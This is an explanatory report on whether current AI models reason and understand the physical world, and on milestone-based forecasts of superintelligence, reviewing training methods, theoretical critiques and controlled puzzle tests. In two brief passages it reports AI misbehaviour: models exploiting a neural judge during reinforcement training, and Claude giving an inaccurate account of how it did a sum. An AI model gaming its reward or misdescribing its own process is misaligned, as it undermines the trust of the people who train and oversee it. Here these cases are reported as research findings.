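# Whether current AI systems reason and understand the physical world, and how near superintelligence is

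## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then further to make it useful. These systems now hold conversations, write software and solve open problems in mathematics, but researchers disagree about what that shows. Some think the systems reason, while others think they only imitate reasoning. Another view is that they handle symbols well but understand little about the physical world, such as what happens to a cup that slides off a table. These disputes are part of a larger one about how near we are to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

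People often treat four questions as one: whether current systems reason, whether they understand the physical world, whether superintelligence requires either ability, and how soon it could come. An answer to one rarely settles another. A robot's failure to load a dishwasher is evidence about its physical skill, but it counts against superintelligence being near only if superintelligence needs physical skill. A model that proves a theorem has done what most people would call reasoning, but it might still fail to notice that a stack of plates is about to topple. Showing that current systems don't really reason would not establish how far off superintelligence is, since they might keep improving by whatever means they do use.

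### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network works through an enormous collection of text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual token, averaged over the text. The loss for a single token is about 1.39 if the network gave it a probability of one in four, and zero if the network was certain of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts,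 pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

The result is a base model, which continues text by producing one token, adding it to the text, and running again on the longer text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and by rewarding the answers that people prefer. The pretraining objective doesn't include truth, logic or physics, so the network learns them only as far as they help it predict the text.

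Reasoning models grew out of a 2022 finding that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt asked them to work step by step. Reasoning models are trained to write such steps, called a "chain of thought", without being asked. According to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This method works most directly on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and reliably.

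The leading American laboratories keep their recipes to themselves, so one of the most useful public accounts comes from a Chinese company. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning first and its answer second. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple rule checked the final answer, or a compiler ran the program against tests, and a smaller rule checked the layout. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

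advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, while other terms in the formula keep each step small. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

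Over 10,400 such steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The model more often stopped partway, wrote "wait" and tried another approach, although no one had given it examples of this. The text was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek corrected these problems with additional training before releasing the finished model.

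This recipe bases the reward only on the final answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the steps behind it are good or bad. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge answers to these problems because models learn to exploit such a judge in large training runs. This limits the method to tasks whose answers can be checked mechanically, and there are many more of those in mathematics and programming than in, say, history or management.

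*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code around the model that lets it act. The model writes a command, perhaps to run a program or open a web page. The harness carries it out and adds the result, such as an error message, to the text the model reads. The model uses that result to write its next command, and the loop continues until the task is finished or abandoned. The harness may also store notes and check results, so an agent's success can't be credited to the model alone. For example, when an agent finds a proof with the help of a program that rejects every faulty step, the proof's rigour is partly due to that program.

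The field's vocabulary makes these questions harder to judge. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained of "wishful mnemonics", where researchers called part of a program UNDERSTAND and then treated the label as a finding. He suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to the names of tests. Programs had outscored people on a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name, partly by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers read better than humans. The terms "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" can mislead in the same way, since the first refers to a way of training a network and the second to the text the network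 produces before answering.

### Three standards for reasoning

The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed use three different standards for judging whether G0034 reasons. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI looks for correct results on problems that matter, and finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than what supposedly lies behind it. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whatever one calls that, which means using a general procedure reliably on new cases. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason", so the internal process must also be right.

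Judging a system by its results and judging it by its internal process can lead to different conclusions. For example, a program could store the answers to all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Given 36 + 59, it retrieves the stored answer, 95. It answers every such question correctly, so it is perfect by the standard of results. Given 136 + 59, it returns nothing, because it has no procedure for adding. An examiner who tested only numbers from 0 to 99 could not tell this program from one that adds.

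Real language models are stranger than the lookup table. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces this sum through the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. One path estimated the total, and another worked out the last digit exactly. Together they gave 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. Yet when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them separately, without such guidance.

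This process is plainly not the one taught in schools. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix and appear to add them as if moving around a clock face. On a clock with ten hours, moving 9 hours on from 6 lands on 5, which is the last digit of 36 + 59. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a less flattering description, a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that together usually produce the right number. The disagreement shows that the third standard is ambiguous, because "right" could mean "like a human's" or "sound for the task". The second reading seems much better, since we accept a computer's addition even though it works in binary.

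Under the middle standard, errors alone do not prove that the procedure is missing, since someone who knows long multiplication can still slip on a pair of eight-digit numbers. It is more useful to know whether errors become more common when the problem gets longer or when only its wording changes.

Which standard matters most depends on what one wants to know. A proof is correct no matter how the model found it, and when answers are easy to check, results may be enough. Mitchell herself compares the case to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which scientists use without knowing what associations it relies on. If nobody can check the answer, trust has to rest on the procedure or the process.

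### World models and physical understanding

The dispute about whether AI systems understand the physical world depends on the meaning of "world model", another overused term. The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who asked in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) how an engineer can know that a bridge will bear a train without building one and sending a train across. He answered that in thinking, the engineer translates the situation into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the bridge. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and act on the best.

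By Craik's account, a model has to work like the thing it imitates in the respects that matter at the time, but it need not look like it. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It models the tide because it combines oscillations in the way the tide does, so its output rises and falls with the water. Craik also granted that any working model differs from the original and must break down somewhere, so an occasional failure does not disqualify it.

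AI researchers took up the idea of world models early and at one point nearly dropped it. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, from September 2025, describes how hand-built models of toy blocks on a table in the late 1960s failed to scale up to realistic settings, and how the roboticist Rodney Brooks concluded in the 1980s that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they could build such models from experience. Their use also led to two different meanings of the term.

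In one use of the term, a world model is an internal representation that may form in any network, whatever its makers trained it to do. For example, a language model trained only on lists of moves in a board game might come to represent the board. Researchers examine the inside of the network to find out whether it has. The rival hypothesis is again the bag of heuristics, meaning that the network has learned many local rules that don't together represent the board.

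In the other use, a world model is a system that engineers build to predict the results of actions. It estimates P(next state | current state, action), the probability of each way the world could be a moment from now, given how it is and what the agent does. A robot with a good estimate can predict the results of several possible movements before making one. Since a camera never shows everything, the system must also keep track of what is out of view.

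*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes a related distinction between models for understanding and models for prediction, and points out that each can fail while scoring well on the other's measure. A network may have an accurate internal state but generate poor images. A video generator may produce a beautiful film of a ball rolling behind a sofa, yet be useless for controlling a robot because it no longer represents where the ball is. In practice, the term "world model" is used even more loosely. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object called world models, including video predictors and generators of synthetic training data.

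So the claim that language models have no world model can be true in the engineers' sense and false in the other. Yann LeCun, who argues that text prediction is the wrong foundation for machine intelligence, wants systems with a world model in the engineers' sense, and finding a representation of a game board inside a language model would not meet his demand. Physical understanding is the ability to predict how objects behave and act accordingly, including in situations unlike those seen in training. A system could have a world model in either sense that is too narrow or inaccurate to provide this ability.

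### Superintelligence and the milestones before it

Superintelligence can usefully be defined as AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", but forecasters need something they could recognise when it arrives. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, largely drops the popular term "artificial general intelligence" as too vague and uses a series of milestones instead. The main ones, in order, are these.

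| Milestone | What the AI can do |
| --- | --- |
| Automated Coder | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace the company's human researchers as well, including in the choice of what to investigate |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Outdo top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

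In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the second milestone as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. For research skill, the AI Futures Project measures the "twice the margin" in the last row in standard deviations: if a company's best researcher is three above the median, a superintelligent one is nine above.

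The first two milestones concern only the work of making AI. They come first because of the hypothesis of recursive self-improvement, in which AI that does AI research would produce better AI, which would then do that research better. The order doesn't determine how much time separates the milestones. In the project's simulations, getting from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until much more computing power is available. The project calls its conversion from research skill to general ability very rough.

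The project measures "virtually all cognitive tasks" by whether an AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. This excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so a system could count as superintelligent without being able to control a robot hand. It would still need some physical understanding, because some desk jobs, such as designing bridges, require it.

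However, building a superintelligence may take more than its definition requires. Mitchell argued in 2021, from research on how human concepts depend on perception and movement, that intelligence may not be separable from a body and the common sense that comes with one. If she is right, a machine may need something like physical experience to become superintelligent even at office work. But her evidence is about people, and the way Claude does sums shows that a network can reach the same result as a person by a method no person uses.

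## Theoretical arguments about what text prediction can learn

Critics have offered several arguments that predicting text can never lead to reasoning or physical understanding, based on the training data, the arithmetic of long answers, the design of the networks and the nature of language. If any of these arguments were conclusive, there would be little point in testing models for those abilities, but each has a premise that a defender can reasonably question.

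### The data comparison

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs. His best-known argument against relying on text compares a language model with a small child. In the lecture *World Models*, LeCun (2026) put it roughly as follows.

1. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is 90 terabytes (TB).
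2. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Two million optic nerve fibres carry about 1 byte a second each, so the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or about 115 TB.
3. The child understands the physical world far better than the model does, although a person would need 400,000 years to read the model's text.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs data from the real world, and text won't be enough.

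He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026), which hosted the lecture.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. Two years earlier, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) assumed 10 bytes a second per fibre and a smaller training set, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the model. His current figures give the child less than a third more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 10 million bits a second for each retina, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes, which is close to his current figure. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience article, gives only a million bits a second, which would cut the child's total to 14 TB at most.

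The bigger problem is that bytes don't measure how much there is to learn. What a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next. LeCun's answer, recorded in Le's (2025) blog post *Model Distillation*, is that a system needs redundancy to learn by predicting missing parts of its data. Some redundancy is necessary, since nothing can learn to predict pure noise, but an hour of film of a white wall is extremely redundant and teaches almost nothing.

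In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the useful part. Their "epiplexity" is, roughly, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power takes from data into its model, leaving out detail it can't predict. Comparing a trillion tokens of each, they estimated that text held more epiplexity than images or video, and that video held less than images of the same resolution. In a smaller experiment, over 99% of the information in a set of small pictures was unpredictable pixel detail. These results are compatible with LeCun's view that predicting pixels is a mistake. His alternative design, JEPA, predicts a more abstract description of the scene. Epiplexity also doesn't show whether any of the structure in the data concerns physical events, such as a cup falling.

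People born blind are a harder case for the argument, because they miss the whole 115 TB and still learn that a cup pushed off a table will fall. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also quotes older estimates that put touch at a million bits a second and hearing at a hundred thousand. Over 16,000 hours, the two add up to about 8 TB, less than a tenth of the model's text. So the volume of visual data can't explain a child's competence. This doesn't show that text would be enough, because a blind child handles objects and feels what happens to them.

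LeCun's own work also suggests that the amount of sensory data isn't the main obstacle. His lecture describes V-JEPA 2, a system trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. Yet he says in the same lecture that robots come nowhere near a ten-year-old at clearing a dinner table. Children also learn from far fewer words than models do. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a deliberately high estimate of 105 million words heard by the age of four, while LeCun's figure for a model is 20 trillion. Perhaps seeing and touching things lets a child manage with so few words, which would support his case. The comparison is good evidence that children learn more efficiently than current networks, but weak evidence that the missing knowledge can't be learned from text. It also applies less directly to the many models that now train on images as well.

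### Compounding errors

LeCun's other argument concerns long answers, in which each new token depends on those the model has already written. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Cutting e to 0.1% raises this to about 0.90, but the probability for a 1,000-token answer is still only about 0.37. The 2024 slides conclude that such models are "doomed" and can't be fixed without a major redesign. The problem looks even worse for some puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of N disks between pegs in 2^N − 1 moves. At the example error rate of 5% in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a solver would complete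 the five-disk puzzle without a mistake about 20% of the time, and the seven-disk puzzle about 0.15% of the time.

This follows if errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. The version in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (Le Cun, 2025) states the independence assumption, which matters a great deal. For example, a model that makes no errors on half its problems and errs at 2% of steps on the other half has an average error rate of 1%. The formula predicts that it would solve 37% of 100-step problems and about 0.004% of 1,000-step problems, but it would actually solve 57% and 50% respectively.

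Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens hardly matter anyway. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, and propose separate error rates for k "key" tokens and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer can go seriously wrong, each with probability 1%, the answer is right about 40% of the time. They hypothesize that reliability may stop falling as answers get longer, because the number of these key tokens grows more slowly than the total. This fits badly with their own evidence. If key tokens are a stable 9% of the text, their number grows in proportion to its length, and reliability still falls exponentially, but more slowly than if every token could go seriously wrong.

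The more serious objection is that the formula doesn't account for repair. It counts an answer as failed at the first wrong token, even if the model later corrects the mistake. Suppose a model errs at 1% of steps, then catches and fixes nine errors in ten. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected error from 0.37 to 0.90. With a perfect check after each step, the model can retry until it passes, and errors don't accumulate. A compiler or proof checker comes close to a perfect check for some kinds of mistake. Majumdar (2026) proves in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that a verifier that intermittently checks and corrects the text can limit the accumulated error.

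In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview published by LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun describes systems that generate many candidates and pick the best as "no longer pure LLMs". The distinction is fair, but it saves the argument by limiting it to systems that fewer people now rely on. It also leaves out DeepSeek's model, which learned to write "wait" and try again without a separate program to choose among its attempts.

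Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which errors stay in the text and raise the later error rate. The rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean text and c is the strength of the effect. With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the error rate at step 100 would be about 7%. Nobody has fitted these numbers to a real language model. Whether models correct errors faster than errors accumulate has to be measured, and the growth in the length of tasks that models complete is much better evidence on this than the formula.

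### What one pass through the network can compute

Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, and each position can draw on information from earlier ones. LeCun objects that this allows only a constant number of computational steps between input and output, however hard the problem is. The argument is that some problems need more sequential steps as they get longer, so a single pass, with its fixed number of steps, can't solve them at every length.

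*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems that compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. These theorems show that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0 in a single pass. A problem is in TC0 if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates include "majority" gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1.

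If a widely believed conjecture is true, no TC0 circuit can work out where five cups on a table end up after a list of swaps, such as "swap the second and the fourth", for lists of every length. Even so, a network with a few dozen layers could in principle handle enormous lists by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, which takes only 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps. Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind, so a fixed depth is much more limiting for them.

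Writing out intermediate results gives the model a form of memory and lets the number of sequential steps grow with the number of tokens written. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each pass has to apply only one swap to the latest order. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without one. With no limit on the intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

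The content of the extra tokens matters. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal show that adding blank tokens gives a fixed-depth transformer exactly the power of TC0. Blank tokens let the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Running the same layers repeatedly increases its power further, as does writing real intermediate results, though these must be produced one after another.

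The objection is therefore correct about a single pass but not about reasoning models. However, the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The theorems also allow inputs of any length, whereas a real model has a fixed maximum. And if a computation needs 10,000 written steps, the model must get them right or correct its mistakes, so the question of errors applies here too.

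### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher at Arizona State University, accepts that reasoning models produce impressive results but doubts the usual explanation. He told Quanta Magazine that there is "no extra magic" in them. Given how these models learn, he thinks it implausible that they would describe their reasoning step by step before answering, because that is harder than guessing the solution. His working hypothesis is that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the intermediate tokens make a useful continuation more likely, whatever they mean, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

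The hypothesis would explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where training can select the continuations that pass a check. It also predicts an "inference horizon", a limit, set by training, on the number of steps a model can follow. As evidence for this limit, Kambhampati cites the sudden collapse of models' performance on longer puzzles. OpenAI's Bubeck rejects this evidence, attributing the collapse to a training quirk in older models that he says is absent in models since GPT-5.5.

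A new proof seems like the kind of evidence that could refute the retrieval hypothesis. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and it can't have retrieved a proof that didn't exist. Kambhampati can reply that the model combined known pieces, but human mathematicians do that too. If any recombination counts as retrieval, the hypothesis no longer rules anything out.

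A better test would use a task where retrieval and a general procedure would give different results, such as the five cups. There are ten possible swaps, so there are 10^30 different lists of 30 swaps, while LeCun estimates that the training text contains roughly 3 × 10^13 tokens. A model that answered nearly all such lists correctly could not be recalling the lists. It might recall what one swap does and repeat that 30 times, but this is what Linzen means by applying an algorithm reliably. A stronger test would use newly invented rules and lists far longer than any in the training text. Success there would refute any version of the hypothesis worth defending. If accuracy fell when only the wording or the rules became unfamiliar, with the number of steps unchanged, that would support the hypothesis.

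### Form and meaning

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known philosophical argument that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone, however much it sees. They held that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as the things a speaker intends to talk about, and that a language model trains only on form. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It gets by in small talk, but when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are.

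Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend a similar view of text-only models in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They argue that such a model answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon because that is the likeliest continuation, and that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. They are right that the training target does not include truth.

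Still, what people write depends partly on the world. Suppose the only information a body of text contains about a country is the road distances between its towns, and that the roads are straight. A reader could reconstruct the map from these distances and use it to work out a distance that the text never gives. They couldn't tell which way was north or whether the map was a mirror image, and they couldn't point to any of the towns. Training a network to predict such text puts pressure on it to represent the map, because a map captures the distances more compactly than a list does.

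Finzi and colleagues offer a more exact version of this reply. They trained networks to predict what a row of cells would look like after many steps, with every cell changing according to the same simple rule. Networks without enough computing power to apply the rule repeatedly learned more structure as their computing power grew. The researchers interpret this as learning to recognise "gliders", patterns that travel along the row, and to predict what happens when they collide. The rule contains no gliders. Past a certain amount of computing power, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better, probably because they had learned the rule itself. So a predictor can learn useful concepts that nobody put into the process that generated its data.

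None of this guarantees that a language model learns the right concepts about cups and tables. It may learn simpler regularities that predict the text nearly as well, and only examining trained networks can show which it has learned. It also doesn't answer Bender and Koller's argument if meaning requires a direct connection to things, since the reader with the map still can't point to a town. But for predicting what happens to the cup, the relevant test seems to be Craik's, which requires the model to work like the thing it represents. A network that also trains on photographs, or on whether the programs it writes run, is no longer learning from form alone.

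## Controlled tests of reasoning

A controlled test compares versions of a problem that differ in one known respect. Some experimenters change the names, numbers or wording but keep the logic the same. Others keep the rules the same and lengthen the problem by known amounts. A model that applies a general procedure should do as well on the reworded problem as on the original, and its accuracy should fall on longer problems only as much as occasional slips would explain. A model that depends on having seen similar problems should do worse as the test problems become less like them.

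*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes outright failure on a task from a subtler problem, in which a model does well on a task but badly on a near copy of it. A benchmark with one fixed set of questions can't detect the subtler problem.

### School arithmetic with new numbers

In 2024, a standard test of mathematical ability was GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems for schoolchildren. It was so widely used that models might have trained on the answers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly from Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. It also included harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question with such a remark,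 Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
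| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the best models' scores. Even the larger drops for small models are open to dispute, because 100 questions is a small sample. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will usually score between 72% and 88%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their differences aren't statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable.

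The irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more, by too much to attribute to chance. Several models hardly improved when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. That hypothesis fits Phi-3-mini much better than o1-preview, whose scores didn't fall when the problems had two more clauses. The study also didn't compare the models with people. Some children might subtract the small kiwis too, because they learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason.

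### Apple's puzzles

A year later, several of the same researchers lengthened puzzles instead. Their main example was the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle used earlier to illustrate compounding errors. The player has a spare third peg but must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. The procedure is the same at every size, which makes the puzzle a good test of whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably.

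*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line must swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given arrangement. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models could not run code. Each made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

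The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their token limits.

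The researchers then put the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping into the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is harder to dismiss than the original collapse, since carrying out a known procedure should take less work than discovering one. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggest that River Crossing puzzles of that size are rarer on the web, which fits the hypothesis of approximate retrieval.

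Sceptics took the study as confirmation of their doubts. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* concluded that even the latest reasoning models failed to reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they had trained on.

Part of the collapse comes from the length of the puzzles, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves required. By the formula for compounding errors, a model that gets 0.27% of moves wrong and never corrects itself would solve about 92% of five-disk puzzles, 50% of eight-disk puzzles, 6% of ten-disk puzzles and practically no 15-disk puzzles. Plotted against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden failure, even though the model is equally reliable at every move.

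But the models did worse than a constant error rate predicts. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzles made errors more likely from early on.

### The replies and the closest thing to a retest

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen credits mostly to Anthropic's Claude Opus, argues that models couldn't have written out the longest solutions. At about 10 tokens a move, a 15-disk solution takes some 330,000 tokens, five times the models' limit of 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Apple's researchers accepted part of this argument and removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens, and a length limit doesn't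 explain an incorrect 40th move.

Lawsen also correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the study had wrongly penalized models for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes and replied that the models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always got it right, though in only a few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a textbook exercise, but it helps explain why giving the models the algorithm made no difference. As Sean Goedecke argued in a blog post, they already knew it. Apple's researchers answer that they got the same result with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar. Either way, these models could know a procedure and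 still be unable to carry it out a few hundred times in a row.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To get round the output limit, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached in the previous one. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without end. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It had far more trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

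All these models are now old. Quanta Magazine reports Bubeck's claim that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem, but gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on models that recent.

The closest thing to a retest, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), uses a different puzzle. A randomly generated rule turns a row of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The rule is a list of terms, each with an on-off switch in the row and three of the row's 12 data positions. A term flips the answer if its switch is on and all three positions hold a 1. The model receives the first part of the list and 32 example rows with their answers, and has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel that out, and find which three positions explain what is left. There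 are 220 possible sets of three positions, so guessing almost never works.

The rules are random, so a model can't have memorised them, and each added term means more work of the same kind. With 15 known terms, the model has to evaluate about 240 active terms across the 32 rows, and with 127, about 2,000. The table shows the number of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both set to high reasoning effort.

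| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

GPT-5.6 is newer than GPT-5.5, so if Bubeck meant that recent models no longer collapse on long problems, this result contradicts him. If he meant only that they no longer fail on the Tower of Hanoi in the way Apple described, he may be right.

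The columns with code matter at least as much. A model has to know what needs doing to write a program that finds the next term, but the models couldn't carry out thousands of small operations in text without making mistakes. An experiment with two smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family supports this. After each model had solved a step with a program, Koplow and colleagues left the program in view but stopped it from running, and accuracy on the next step fell to chance.

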